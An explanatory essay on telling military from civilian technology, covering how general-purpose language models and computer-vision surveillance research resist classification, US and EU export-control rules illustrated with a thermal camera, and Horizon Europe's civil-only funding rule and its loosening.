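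In the study's conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in source code that governments will not want to show each other. Of the technologies they rated, cyber weapons are probably the closest to AI. Nmap, an open-source program that scans computer networks for weaknesses, helps both people breaking into a network and people defending it.

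### Rating a general-purpose language model

Rating a general-purpose language model on the four attributes applies Vaynman and Volpe's framework but is not a finding of their study. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) extended the framework by judging distinguishability separately at each stage, from the data and chips that go into a model to its final deployment. He was then at OpenAI, which develops such models.

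A language model's physical properties reveal almost nothing about whether its use is military or commercial. The model consists of a program and a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When a user types a request, the program splits it into short pieces of text and uses the weights to calculate which piece is likely to come next. It adds a likely piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process does not change the weights, so a hospital summarising patients' notes and an army summarising patrol reports can use identical copies, and nothing in the file would show which copy was whose.

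The file is also easy to move. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, accessed large models through their developers' ordinary online interfaces. It ran small models, with compressed weights, on a gaming laptop to simulate the limited memory and power available to troops in the field.

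Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The inspectors measured neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's weights how it produces its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would reveal only what a model can do, which is not enough to tell a military project from a commercial one when an army and a hospital both want a model that summarises text well.

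The development pathway is mostly shared as well. Developers begin with pre-training, when a model learns general patterns from a vast collection of text. This takes far more data than any later adaptation, and both military and civilian users can build on the resulting model. Hickey rates distinguishability as low for training data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for computing power. Combat chips often need to be tough and secure more than fast, which sets some of them apart, but intelligence analysis or military research could run on off-the-shelf chips.

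Uranium enrichment can also serve civilian or military purposes, but inspectors can keep account of uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes a similar count of specialised AI chips, while noting that nuclear inspections offer no obvious model for checking software. Inspectors could use a chip count to estimate how much training a country could do, but not to tell who would use the models.

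Converting a commercial model to military use can be very fast because the quickest methods don't change its weights. A user can write instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples of the task. A program can also search the user's documents and paste the relevant passages into each request, so that the model can answer questions about an army manual it never saw in training. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both methods using Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud service.

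Users can also connect the model to other software. For example, a delivery company can connect it to a database and ask in plain English where its vans are. The model turns the question into a database search, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input text, and the model writes an answer. An army can connect the same model to its own database to find tanks.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from a particular field. On Azure, programmers can do this with only a few calls to a standard interface. For example, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 on new tests of combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations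 and general military knowledge. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 except at one setting on the medical test and one on the general test. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since the same team made the model and the tests. Still, the project shows that a team can make a specialised military model without training one from scratch.

Building a military system requires adapting the model, fitting it to military equipment, and testing it under military conditions. Hickey counts the last two among the costs of conversion. These costs may be considerable, since *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* describes the Department of Defense in 2023 as far behind the commercial sector in using AI.

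Deployment can be almost impossible to observe. If customers reach the model through the developer's own service, the developer can see their accounts and may be able to monitor what they do. If a customer copies the weights onto a network with no outside connection, the developer can't see how people use them. FitzGerald and colleagues intended their model for devices isolated in this way. A developer that licenses a copy to a defence ministry knows who the customer is, but one that publishes its weights may not know who is using them.

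Outsiders also have little evidence for telling military AI from commercial AI. The silos that helped analysts identify missiles were visible from above, but a computer answering questions about artillery looks like any other computer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that some dangerous military uses of AI may not need any facility that is easy to detect. It describes, as a speculative possibility, chips that could detect when they were operating a military drone and lock themselves. Detecting a request to summarise a patrol report would presumably be harder, because summarising is such an ordinary task.

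An unadapted general-purpose model therefore rates low on all four attributes. Many civilian and military organisations can use it, which puts it in the same group as cyber weapons and recent drones, where Vaynman and Volpe think agreements are least likely.

### Whether "AI" is too broad a category

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is a class of technologies and that people should discuss particular systems rather than AI in general. Its survey of military AI includes Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as possible targets using information such as their phone records and changes of address, and GAMECHANGER, which helps US defence staff search their department's policies. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries software, trained on more than 800,000 images, that can lock on to a target without an operator. An engineer who trained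 that software could have recognised its purpose without using Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes.

Wood and colleagues focus mainly on the ethical, legal and practical risks of these systems and do not ask how easily anyone can tell military from civilian work. Their argument still applies here. A target-recognition module and a payroll assistant may both count as AI, but anyone who reads their specifications can tell which one helps to aim a weapon.

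Military AI systems are harder to tell from their civilian counterparts than warships or rockets are. An army and a supermarket could use the same payroll assistant, so identifying the program does not reveal the customer. Wood and colleagues describe how the US Air Force uses AI to help predict which aircraft parts will need repair, following methods that civil aviation had already adopted. An engineer could know exactly what such a program does and still be unsure whether it is for airliners or bombers.

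The two views are closer than they appear. Wood and colleagues endorse comparing AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and Vaynman and Volpe rated the military and civilian uses of both as hard to distinguish. But the engine's rating doesn't mean that a tank is hard to tell from a family car.

Whether it is more useful to look at the broad category or the particular product depends on the stage of development. During pre-training there is usually no particular product to examine, so the broad category is the better choice, and the work is hard to classify. Fine-tuning can provide the first clear evidence. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data are better evidence of a developer's purpose than pre-training data, and a collection of 1.6 million military records leaves little doubt about that purpose. But if a customer adapts the model through written instructions alone, the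 developer may have no such evidence.

The case for looking at particular systems is much stronger once engineers build the model into a product. At this stage, Hickey rates distinguishability as medium for software and high for hardware. His examples include Aegis, a US system designed to stop short- and medium-range missiles but poorly suited to longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could signal to Russia that it was guarding against Iran. More general software might also learn to track longer-range missiles, but Aegis would probably still need different hardware to attack them.

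Hickey says that at deployment, the user determines whether a system is military or civilian. By that standard, an AI payroll assistant is military when an army runs it, even if its code is unchanged. It would still be misleading to say its programmers worked on a weapon.

### What employees can see

The observers in Vaynman and Volpe's study are states watching rivals that may be trying to deceive them. Employees can see more of the code than these states can, but they know less about the customer. For example, a government may have satellite photographs of a military base but no access to the software running there, while a programmer at a subcontractor may work on that software every day without learning which base it is for.

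Vaynman and Volpe expect the signs of an AI system's military purpose to lie in its source code, which an employee may be able to read. An employee may therefore easily identify a military purpose that a rival state would struggle to detect. Someone working on a missile's target-recognition software would probably find the signs quickly, but someone pre-training a general-purpose model might read every line and find none, because no one has yet chosen a particular use for it.

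Employees can also act on weaker evidence than states can. A government that misjudges a rival's factory may later face weapons it did not expect, so it has reason to demand something close to proof. An engineer deciding whether to stay in a job can act on a good guess. Test images full of tanks would be strong evidence of military use. A requirement that the software run without an internet connection would be weaker evidence, since hospitals and banks may want that too. However, most of this evidence is inside the firm, and a job applicant usually sees it only after accepting the offer.

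## How much computer-vision research feeds surveillance, from papers and patents

Papers and patents are public, so a job applicant can read them before accepting an offer. Two research groups have used papers to estimate how much of computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, serves surveillance. One group found that 90% of the papers in its sample extract data about people, while the other found surveillance tasks in 5.5% of papers. Both can be right because they counted different things. Not all surveillance is military, since shops and police forces also watch people, but they use much of the same software as the armed forces.

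### How a camera system follows a person

A system that follows people usually begins with detection, in which software draws a box around each person in a single frame of video. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a woman crossing a square is recorded as one path with one number. When she walks into another camera's view, she gets a new number. Re-identification compares the appearance of the two figures, such as their clothes and build, and merges the numbers if they seem to match. According to *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025), most systems track people within each camera first and then match them across cameras.

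So far the system has followed her without identifying her. Recognition identifies her by comparing her face or gait (the way she walks) with stored records of known people. Some systems also try to recognize what people are doing. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* describes street-camera software that detects people, tracks them and then classifies their actions.

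*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system that covers most of this sequence. The researchers developed it for a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme aims to recognise people from up to a kilometre away and from drones as high as 400 metres.

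FarSight's main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so the team kept a detection only when a second, general-purpose detector also found a body there. The tracker links the most certain detections first, then the less certain ones. It also stores each person's appearance, which helps it recognize someone who leaves the scene and returns. Separate models then turn the face, gait and body shape into numbers that a computer can compare with its records. A final step gives the most weight to whichever of the three the video shows best.

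Different users need different parts of this sequence.

| Step | Driverless car | Shop | Police force | Drone operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices a pedestrian | Counts customers | Finds people in street footage | Finds a lost hiker, or someone to watch |
| Tracking | Predicts where the pedestrian is heading | Follows a customer along an aisle | Follows a suspect across a square | Keeps a moving person in view |
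| Re-identification | Not needed for driving | Follows a customer from aisle to aisle | Finds the suspect on another street's camera | Finds the person again after losing sight of them |
| Recognition by face or gait | Not needed for driving | Needed only to pick out particular people | Puts a name to the suspect | Needed only to pick out particular people |

A driverless car has to detect pedestrians but doesn't need to identify them. *PAVE* (2025) describes a dataset of driving images in which boxes mark the pedestrians but software has blurred their faces and vehicle number plates. According to *trajdata* (2023), four other driving datasets, including Waymo's, also have blurred faces and plates. Software has to detect a face before it can blur it.

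Some drone operators also need only the first step. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers and lists several collections of aerial images for search and rescue, including one for finding swimmers at sea. It also describes Gorgon Stare, a 2011 Pentagon system whose 368 cameras could monitor any person or vehicle in an area ten kilometres square.

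Recognising people from the air is much harder than finding them. One face-recognition program scored 99% on photographs taken from the ground, 17% on drone footage of people who cooperated, and 5% when the drone filmed them covertly. These tests date from 2019, and systems such as FarSight have since added gait and body shape to make up for poor views of the face. The extra difficulty helps an engineer judge a project, because few customers need to recognise a face from hundreds of metres up, whereas almost anyone with a camera might want to detect people.

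### Papers and the patents that cite them

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) matched papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the most influential in the field, to the patents that cite them. *Nature* published the final version in 2025. The study covers more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia's press release *How computer-vision research is used in surveillance technology* (2025).

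The team read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely and judged that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The 2023 preprint breaks these totals down, listing each document under the most specific kind of data it covers.

| Kind of data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places that people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
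| Other personal information, such as preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

About seven in ten papers dealt with people's bodies. The link to surveillance is weaker for papers about places. One paper is in that group because it describes how to divide a scene into objects and uses a picture of an office as its example.

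Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. They do so because they follow scholars who argue that the mere possibility of monitoring makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. On that view, software that can map an office matters even if its makers never meant to watch anyone there. But the definition does not distinguish between a camera used to keep a car from hitting a child and one used to track the child's movements.

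The 90% figure also covers only papers cited by at least one patent, and research with a commercial use may involve people more often than the rest of the field does. Because the sample had only 100 papers, the true figure even for patent-cited papers could easily be a few points higher or lower.

### What the patent count can show

For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues used a cruder, automated test. In the preprint, a patent counts as a surveillance patent if its text contains any of 57 words and phrases. The list includes "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "military", but also "pedestrian", "street", "office", "hand" and "purchase". The team checked each candidate word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Even so, the test would probably count a patent on a vision system for driverless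 cars, because the text would be likely to include "pedestrian" or "street".

The number of computer-vision papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, mostly because more papers were cited by patents of any kind. The preprint counts 664 patent-cited papers from the 1990s, half of them linked to surveillance patents, and 2,327 from the 2010s, 79% of them linked. If the share had stayed at half, the number of linked papers would still have grown 3.5-fold.

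The increase from 50% to 79% is still large, and the papers' titles provide some evidence for it that does not depend on the 57 words. Titles from the 1990s more often contained general terms such as "edge" and "surfaces", while those from the 2010s more often contained "person" and "action".

A patent's owner may never build the system it describes, and may list uses that nobody ever pursues, since naming an extra use is easy. A patent can also cite a paper as background without relying on its method. Because "army" and "advertisement" count equally as signs of surveillance, the total doesn't show how many of the patents have a military purpose.

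Company histories can supply the missing link between research and use. According to Queen Mary University of London, Sean Gong, a professor there, founded Vision Semantics in 2007 to build on his research into re-identification, which aims to find one person across many cameras. Veritone, an AI company, acquired the technology in 2022 and used it in a tracking product. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* reports that US police forces and universities use a Veritone tool called Track, apparently the same product, and that the Department of Defense uses other Veritone tools. Given the aim of re-identification, a researcher in Gong's laboratory before 2007 could have foreseen a police use fairly easily, but could not have known which company would sell the technology.

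The university calls re-identification "privacy preserving" because it does not use faces or other physical characteristics. That is hard to reconcile with Biometric Update's description of Track, which follows people by attributes that include gender, hair and body size. Leaving out the face makes it harder to identify someone by name but does not stop police from following them.

### People described as "objects"

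Kalluri and colleagues found that researchers and inventors often wrote "objects" when they meant people. One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". The text of one paper on classifying objects never mentions humans, but tiny lettering in its first figure lists "person" and "person sitting" among the classes. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the study's authors, says this usage is dehumanising and makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people.

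Researchers also have an ordinary technical reason to say "object". The same detection method can learn to find people, dogs or suitcases, depending on the labelled images used to train it, so a researcher who improves the method improves it for all of them. But even when a firm uses the term honestly, an applicant who sees "object detection" in a job advertisement cannot tell whether the objects are people. The applicant would learn more from the figures in the firm's papers and patents, or from asking what its training images show.

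### A much lower count from Georgetown

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked at a far larger collection. It contained roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers in English from 2015 to 2019. They used a language model to pick out the research tasks that each title and abstract mentioned, and then searched for six tasks relevant to watching people:

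- recognising faces
- re-identifying people
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system

About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, mentioned at least one of these. The share hardly changed over the five years, and in most regions it was between 4% and 8%. Re-identification research grew much faster than the field as a whole, from 150 papers in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, but it was too small to change the overall share much.

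Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative. They left out vehicle tracking and techniques such as removing noise from images, which improves wedding photographs as well as surveillance footage. They also left out broad terms like "video surveillance" and "public safety", but the share would still have been below 7% with these included, so the result doesn't depend much on how many surveillance terms are on the list.

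The 5.5% figure is much more sensitive to how general-purpose research is counted. About half of the 68,400 computer-vision papers from 2019 in which the model found a task mentioned common general tasks such as object detection. Progress on these tasks can help surveillance without being counted in the 5.5%. The most cited re-identification paper of 2019 reported high accuracy at following people across six cameras in a supermarket. The paper suggested that most of the field's recent progress had come from better general methods for training neural networks, not from methods specific to re-identification.

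The count also leaves out classified research and work that companies never publish. Acharya and colleagues warn that this work may focus on different tasks or on applying existing methods. Military projects are more likely than most to be secret, so published papers are an especially poor measure of how many exist.

### One paper under both definitions

*The Pedestrian Patterns Dataset* (Mokhtari and Wagner, 2020) shows how differently the two definitions work. Mokhtari and Wagner filmed the same three driving routes repeatedly for a week and ran a pedestrian detector on the video to count the people in each frame. They wanted to help driverless cars predict how risky a route would be at a given time.

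Under Kalluri and colleagues' rules, this paper counts as extracting data about human bodies, so it would fall within the 90%. Their preprint gives pedestrian detection with no stated purpose as an example of surveillance. Mokhtari and Wagner's paper would probably not count under the Georgetown rules. The Georgetown list includes "person detection", "people counting" and "crowd density", but the paper's abstract uses "pedestrian detection" and none of these phrases. The paper came out in January 2020, just after the Georgetown period ended, so this comparison is a test of the rules and not a result from either study.

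If Mokhtari and Wagner had written "person detection", the paper would have counted under both rules without any change to their software. The Georgetown list can also overcount, because it includes "face detection". A paper about finding pedestrians' faces to blur them could therefore count as surveillance research.

The choice of papers explains some of the gap between 90% and 5.5%. One group sampled patent-cited papers from a single conference, while the other covered the whole field. Neither group applied its rules to the other's papers, so the size of this effect is unknown. The definitions probably matter more, because people, streets and offices appear in so much computer-vision research.

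The 5.5% is closer to the share of research with a stated task that is especially useful for watching people. The 90% is closer to the share that someone could use for watching people, at least among papers that patents cite. An engineer who wants to avoid surveillance work can't tell from either figure whether the customer for a particular project is a carmaker, a shop or an army.

A graded score, like the one Gao and Ding gave Estonian research projects, would avoid some of the problems with relying on single words. They built their scale by comparing 5,449 abstracts on war or crisis with 5,449 others from the same fields and years, and calculating which words and two-word phrases distinguished the two groups. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" would then change a paper's score, but not necessarily its category.

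Of the eight areas of crisis-related technology scored, the wording of projects in the Estonian records moved furthest towards computer science after 2014. But the average score for that area rose only from 0.0072 to 0.0091, on a scale from −1 to 1. A method like this can detect a small trend across thousands of projects, but it is much less useful for judging a single project. The records also leave out classified defence research.

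### Whether "basic research" hides a military aim

Papers and patents contain what researchers and inventors chose to write, so they may leave out military uses that a funder named in its call for proposals. Widder and colleagues studied US defence funding calls and found battlefield uses even in calls for basic research. They say the "basic research" label gives academics "moral wiggle room".

Widder and colleagues argue that when a call for basic research requires relevance to national security, applicants have good reason to describe their research in the department's terms. They think that doing so gradually teaches academics to see problems as the department does.

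They also identify a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method for its success elsewhere, then point out that it fails under more realistic conditions and ask for research to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, officials mentioned the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. Such calls offer academics an interesting open question while directing their research toward the conditions the department cares about.

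Two of the calls concern computer vision. A 2009 call in a basic research programme was for systems that could imitate how primates focus on important points while still taking in the whole scene. In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles. The camera was to recognise events such as a person leaving a building or a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and send alerts by text message. Widder and colleagues see a similar interest in humanlike vision in both calls, but did not trace whether results from the first programme reached the second. They suggest that studying the contracts that followed such calls would deepen their work.

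There is a reasonable case for calling this work basic research. The Department of Defense's definition of the term is close to the OECD's, so a project can meet it even if the funder hopes for a weapon in twenty years. The results are also often open to everyone, including hospitals and rival armies. Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the department, requires by default that researchers be free to publish the work the department funds.

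The label can also give researchers a place to stop. One funding call, for research on networks of battlefield devices, pays for the core work as basic research and offers a separate route to funding for applied research. A scientist willing to study how such networks behave, but not to build one for an army, could take only the basic research grant.

Widder and colleagues' strongest evidence is the calls for proposals, which openly mention field artillery and the battlefield. Applicants have presumably read the calls, so this evidence also weakens the claim that the "basic research" label hides anything from them. The label may hide more from a doctoral student who joins the project a year later and hears only that the work is basic research.

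Universities' own categories can mislead in a similar way. In debating the ethics of military money, Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists have distinguished weapons research from other research. Widder and colleagues report that the non-weapons category was broad enough to include Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, because the university had not put any weapons on it. The category describes what the university built, so a new engineer could not learn from it what the army wanted the vehicle for.

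The funding call is better evidence of what the department wants, and it is often easy to find. Widder and colleagues downloaded the calls they studied from a public government website. Unless the programme is classified, a student could look up the call behind a project there before joining it.

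## How export law and research funders draw the line

Officials who license exports or award research grants must decide whether something is military before they can approve or reject an application, so their rules are good evidence of which tests people can apply in practice. Export lists mainly classify items by what they can do, and licensing officers then look at who will receive them. The European Union's research programme has tested what a project is for, though EU institutions are now loosening that test.

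### The order in which US law sorts an item

US exporters check two lists in a fixed order, starting with the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. It covers weapons and other equipment with a distinctly military role. If the item isn't there, they check the Commerce Control List in the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. Most items on that list are dual-use, but exporters first check its "600 series" of less sensitive military items, such as many parts for army vehicles. Items on neither list that are still under the Commerce Department's authority fall into a class called EAR99. This class includes most consumer goods, which usually need no licence unless the destination, buyer or use is a problem.

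Many entries on both lists cover anything "specially designed" for a purpose. The commercial regulations define the term in two steps. The first step covers an item if its development gave it the properties responsible for the performance described in the entry. It also covers any part, accessory or program for use with a listed item.

The second step releases some of those parts, accessories and programs, but not complete machines. It releases ordinary screws, whatever they are used in, and any part that matches one already used in an uncontrolled product that has reached production. Other exceptions depend on what the developers knew. Suppose a firm develops a connector for both a controlled military radio and a taxi radio. The connector is not specially designed for the military radio if documents from the time of development show that the firm had both in mind. A connector developed for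 no particular product is also released, even if an army later puts it in a missile without changing it.

For these exceptions, an engineer's old design notes can matter more than sales records. Funding can also matter, because in several categories, including imaging, the munitions list covers equipment still in development if the Department of Defense is paying for it. One exclusion applies if the contract identifies the equipment as being for both civil and military use, so the contract's wording can change how the same engineering work is classified.

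### Classifying a thermal camera

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses its own money to develop a thermal camera for finding heat leaks in buildings. Its detector is a microbolometer, a grid of 640 by 480 tiny elements that warm up when infrared radiation reaches them. The detector responds to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, and the camera produces 30 frames per second.

The exporter first checks the munitions list, whose imaging entries include thermal sights specially designed to mount on a weapon or withstand its recoil. The inspection camera was not designed to do either, and no defence contract funded it. It also was not developed for military use, so the 600 series does not apply.

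The next step is to check category 6 of the commercial list, which covers sensors and lasers. Entry 6A003.b.4.b covers cameras with microbolometer grids that respond in this range of wavelengths, but a note excludes cameras that produce no more than 9 frames per second. The inspection camera produces 30 frames per second, so it is on the list. It also has 307,200 detector elements, which is above a separate threshold of 111,000, so stricter licensing rules apply.

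Small changes to the camera would lead to different results.

| Version of the camera | US classification | EU dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle sight, 30 frames per second | Munitions list | Member states' military lists apply instead |
| Building inspection, 30 frames per second | 6A003.b.4.b | 6A003.b.4.b |
| Building inspection, 9 frames per second | 6A993.a, a less restrictive entry | Not listed |
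| Driver's aid that stops working outside its car | 6A993.a | Not listed |

The US and EU entries match because both come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on what to control. A slow frame rate barely affects a search for draughty windows but makes a moving target harder to follow. The exception for cars requires a mechanism that disables the camera when someone removes it from the vehicle. Both rules use a feature that an inspector can check in place of the camera's purpose. This works for cameras because their civilian and military users often want different performance. It is still a rough substitute, as the 30-frame camera shows, because its makers intended it only for use on buildings.

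### Buyers, uses and covert surveillance

After classifying the camera, the exporter has to consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A US rule specific to thermal cameras requires a licence for export to any country except Canada if the seller knows that a foreign military will use the camera or that someone will build it into military equipment. This applies even to the version with 9 frames per second. "Knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking an obvious question.

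The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) has a narrower rule for unlisted items. Exporters may need authorisation if the item could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or if it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A 9-frame camera sold to an army in a country that is not under an arms embargo can therefore need a US licence but no authorisation under the EU regulation.

Article 5 of the EU regulation sets separate rules for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed to watch people covertly by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. Exporters need authorisation if the authorities tell them that an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If exporters discover such a risk through their own checks, they must notify the authorities, who then decide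 whether to require authorisation.

Article 5 can apply when the buyer is a police force with no connection to an army. It is also much narrower than the definition of surveillance that Kalluri and colleagues used for computer-vision papers. In guidelines from October 2024, the European Commission said that face-recognition software falls under Article 5 only in some circumstances, because it also has uses such as confirming a person's identity. For such software, the exporter has to work out both what the designers intended and what the customer is likely to do with it.

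### Software and AI models

Export controls also apply to software and technical knowledge. A program made to guide a missile on the munitions list falls under the same regulations as the missile. Published software, however, is generally outside the US commercial regulations, and the EU makes a similar exception for software in the public domain. Betaflight, the open-source program in some Ukrainian attack drones, would presumably qualify. The exceptions exist because a licence makes little sense for software anyone can download, even if it can do harm.

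No technical specification separates civilian from military versions of general-purpose AI models, as frame rate does for some cameras. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because the threshold measured only the amount of training, it could apply to a model for hospitals as well as one for an army. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule, which returned model weights to the general export regulations. It also warned firms that they could need a licence to supply chips or computing services if they knew a customer in a country such as China would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

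The EU's list, as updated in 2025, has no entry for general-purpose models as such. Customers who use a model through its developer's online service don't receive a copy, and US officials have generally not treated this kind of access as an export of the software.

### The civil-only rule in Horizon Europe

Research funders have to tell military from civilian projects earlier than exporters do, often before there is a product to measure. Article 7 of the regulation that set up Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires research and innovation in the main programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications".

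Applicants declare on the application form that their proposal meets this condition. According to the form, the programme cannot fund activities intended for military use. Applicants whose projects involve dual-use items must also confirm that they will follow export law, so the form allows for such items in civil projects. Independent experts judge the proposals, and a separate ethics screening can check whether the work goes beyond civil applications.

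The Commission accepts in its guidance that many technologies are generic and can meet both civil and military needs. Such technologies may qualify for funding if the project's stated objective is civil, according to a December 2024 Al Jazeera article that Saleh quotes in an online forum. A project to improve thermal cameras for firefighters could therefore receive a grant, even if the resulting camera needed an export licence, but a project to fit the camera to a rifle could not.

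This makes the rule workable, but reviewers depend heavily on what applicants write. They can ask whether the objectives, tests and partners make sense for a civil project. They are much less likely to detect a second aim not mentioned in the proposal, and they cannot know what a partner will do with the results after the grant ends.

### The dispute over Israel's participation

Israeli organisations can take part in Horizon Europe because Israel is an associated country, meaning it joined the programme by agreement without being an EU member. The Al Jazeera analysis found that Israeli institutions had received more than €238 million from the EU since 7 October 2023, including €640,000 for Israel Aerospace Industries, a large supplier of the Israeli army. The company's share was about 0.3% of the total, but critics objected to any civil research money going to an arms manufacturer.

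In January 2025, five members of the European Parliament from The Left group told the Commission that some of the company's funding had gone to dual-use projects (Clausen, Kyllönen and colleagues, 2025, *Horizon Europe funds allocated to Israeli activities*). Science|Business' *Research funding has flowed to Israeli defence firms, parliamentary group warns* reports that Christian Ehler, a centre-right member who follows research policy, answered critics by calling Horizon Europe "a civil programme". The Commission had taken the same position on earlier complaints. In a letter quoted in *The EU Commissioner for Research denies any ethical or legal issues*, by the pro-Palestinian campaign network ECCP, the commissioner wrote that ethics screening had found no activities beyond the required civil focus.

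On 28 July 2025 the Commission proposed suspending part of Israel's participation in Horizon Europe. The suspension would affect Israeli entities seeking money from the Accelerator, which the European Innovation Council (EIC) runs for young companies. The EIC is the part of Horizon Europe that helps turn research into products. The suspension would not affect Israeli universities and researchers in collaborative projects, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes partial suspension of Israel's association to Horizon Europe* (2025).

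A parliamentary question later in 2025 accused the Commission of inconsistency for calling the funded work exclusively civil and then proposing this suspension. The Commission's stated reason was a review of Israel's compliance with Article 2 of the EU–Israel Association Agreement, not a breach of the civil-only rule. Article 2 makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an essential part of the relationship. The EU can therefore suspend cooperation for other reasons even when a project is exclusively civil and lawful under the funding rules.

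The Commission said it chose the Accelerator as the part of the programme to suspend because the scheme supports companies whose technologies have potential dual-use applications, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. This gives the critics a better argument, since the Commission had treated potential military use as irrelevant when defending individual grants. Both positions can be correct, as the civil-only rule concerns a project's aim rather than its possible uses, but this means the rule offers little reassurance to someone worried about eventual use.

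The proposal needed a qualified majority, which normally means at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. AURDIP (2025), a French academic campaign group, wrote in November 2025 that the proposal had not secured one.

### Opening the programme to dual-use projects

Eleven days before proposing the suspension, the Commission had announced plans to drop the civil-only rule from the 2028–2034 programme. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said the new programme would be open to "dual use by default", according to the news service Science|Business. EU framework programmes had funded only civil work for about 40 years, and the Commission had previously suggested an exemption only for the EIC.

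A committee report summarised by the European Parliament called for "controlled support" for dual-use research through changes to the current programme, Horizon Europe. A narrower exemption came first, when the European Innovation Council (2026) announced on 17 June 2026 that it would start investing in defence and dual-use technologies that day. Two of its schemes for companies, the Accelerator and STEP Scaleup, can now support firms that plan to sell to both civilian and defence customers. The rest of Horizon Europe remains under the old rule until the programme ends in 2027.

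Member states agreed their position on the next Horizon Europe programme on 26 June 2026 but left the budget for later. The agreed text (Council of the European Union, *Horizon Europe Package*, 2026) provides for some calls exclusively on dual-use technologies and allows dual-use activities in open calls. It also extends the EIC's support to defence start-ups. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) notes that member states limited the budget for defence-only calls.

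Middle East Eye reports that, under the Commission's plans, a whole pillar of the programme will go to military research. The member states' text instead puts defence research in a separate programme, outside the four pillars. Within the pillars, the provisional budget for collaborative research on security, defence industry and space is €6.4 billion out of €175 billion, or less than 4%, and some of that could fund civil research.

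The same text lists military use as a danger when it happens outside the EU, so the concern is now which army might use the research. Its definition of research security includes preventing the transfer of critical knowledge that could be "channelled to military or intelligence purposes in third countries". For defence-related EIC funding, companies from outside the EU would be eligible only if their countries took part in the EU's defence industry programme.

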